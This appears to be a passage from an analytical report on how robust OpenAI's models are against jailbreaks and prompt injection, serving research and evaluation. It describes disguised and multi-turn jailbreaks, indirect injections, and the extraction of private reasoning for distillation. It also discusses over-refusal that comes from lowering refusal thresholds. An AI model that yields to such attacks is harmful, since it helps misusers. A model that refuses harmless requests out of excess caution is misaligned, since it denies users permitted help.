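Scores on jailbreaks are lower. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In OpenAI's August test, Sol without its outer filters had completed only 2 per cent of the advanced security requests, which were probably not disguised. The two tests may contain different kinds of requests, but the contrast suggests that disguising a request can make a model much more likely to comply.

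The gap between Astra and Sol may be partly due to how OpenAI chose the attacks. Its announcement didn't describe the test behind the 91.5 per cent figure, but Astra's system card describes a set of jailbreaks, some about cybersecurity, that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models. Older models will do badly on such a set even if newer ones are no better overall. For example, suppose two models each fail against a fifth of all attacks, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of attacks that beat the older model, the older model would score zero and the newer one 80 per cent.

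Half of the jailbreaks in each part of that set came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had not used in training. In a separate test, attackers could hold a conversation with the model and adjust their strategy, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those it had trained with. This is good evidence of general improvement, although OpenAI designed both the attackers and the defence.

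GPT-Red is also weakest in conversations. It had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several messages than on simple injections, so models trained on its attacks may be less prepared for these.

### Resistance can decline

Developers can't assume that a new model will keep its predecessor's resistance to attack. About two and a half months after Astra's release, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that the company had adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted in the newsletter thezvi). According to the newsletter, the change only partly fixed the problem.

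A model can block more attacks by refusing more requests, without getting better at recognising attacks. Suppose a model rates each request for danger from 0 to 10 and refuses anything above 7. A request that deserves a 9 gets a 6 when an attacker disguises it, so the model answers. Lowering the limit to 5 blocks the disguised request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores 6 or 7. If the model had instead learned to rate the request correctly despite the disguise, it could have refused it with the limit still at 7.

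GPT-6.2 Astra became much better at resisting a different threat. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to extract the private reasoning behind a model's answers. Someone could use that reasoning to train a rival model without the same safeguards. In a test with adaptive attackers, the success rate fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model also had updated protections outside its weights, so we can't tell from this test how much of the improvement came from training. Still, a single score for "robustness" would be misleading, because the model became better at resisting this kind of attack but worse at resisting another.

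A similar reversal had happened a year earlier. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a set of jailbreaks, while the slower "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor. Some of the errors were grading mistakes, but in others the model did handle requests for illicit help worse than before.

Customers who fine-tune a model can do more damage. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) fine-tuned models on a data set of security examples and found that they scored up to 92.50 per cent on a test of security knowledge but became more vulnerable to prompt injection and more likely to disclose sensitive information.

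Security knowledge may not be the cause. The study calls its data "pseudo-malicious", so the training examples probably looked like harmful requests, and learning to answer them could directly teach a model to comply. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards. To separate the causes, researchers could train one copy of a model on the security examples, another on the same amount of ordinary text, and a third on the security examples mixed with refusals. The security content wouldn't be the cause if the second copy lost as much resistance as the first. If the third kept its resistance, developers could easily prevent the loss by adding refusals to the training data.

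Averages can hide this kind of loss. Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift in a model's skills, default behaviour or reliability as forgetting, and found that these change in different ways during post-training. Their category "robustness of competence" concerns how well skills hold up, so a stable score there wouldn't show that a model was still hard to jailbreak. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore needs to test its resistance to jailbreaks separately. Specialist training can also create weaknesses at the task it was meant to improve, as it may have done in the security model that missed rewritten PowerShell scripts.

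### Learned, patched or traded away

Post-training may teach a model resistance that carries over to new kinds of attack, or it may only patch the model against known attacks and their close variants. A developer can also make a model more resistant but less useful, by making it refuse more or do less. All three seem to have contributed to OpenAI's results.

OpenAI deliberately patches known weaknesses. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attackers to find and fix weaknesses in a browser agent before criminals exploit them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds still fail. Patches are useful even if they don't generalise, because attackers then need time to find something new. A good example of patching is the class of injection that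 GPT-Red's forerunner discovered. GPT-5.1 resisted it 5.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 95.9 per cent, but OpenAI knew about the attack before it trained GPT-5.6.

The tests with unfamiliar attackers and tasks suggest that the models learned to resist attacks rather than memorising examples. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the test attacks even though they were stronger than the ones it had trained on, which memorisation is unlikely to explain. Astra's results against quite different attackers also support this. But neither result means that a model has learned a rule it will always follow. Wolf and colleagues' theorem suggests that a suitable prompt can bring back even very rare behaviour unless training has removed it completely. Astra never followed the instructions on the message board, but some indirect injections succeeded against it in the other tests.

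The tradeoff between safety and usefulness is clearest in safeguards outside the model. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this creates friction for harmless users. Making the model itself safer doesn't always require this tradeoff. In OpenAI's tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. For accounts it considers risky, however, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests, which gives up some usefulness for safety.

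All these results also assume that the attacker can't retrain the model. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model, so its resistance to clever prompts protects people using an unmodified copy much more than it restrains someone who wants to misuse the model.

A stronger test would give outside attackers a finished model, a fixed budget and the freedom to adapt, without telling them what the model's training had covered. At the same time, the testers would measure how often the model refused harmless requests, to distinguish better judgement from extra caution. They would also have to repeat the test after every further round of training, since a newer model can be less resistant to attack than its predecessor, as GPT-6.2 was.
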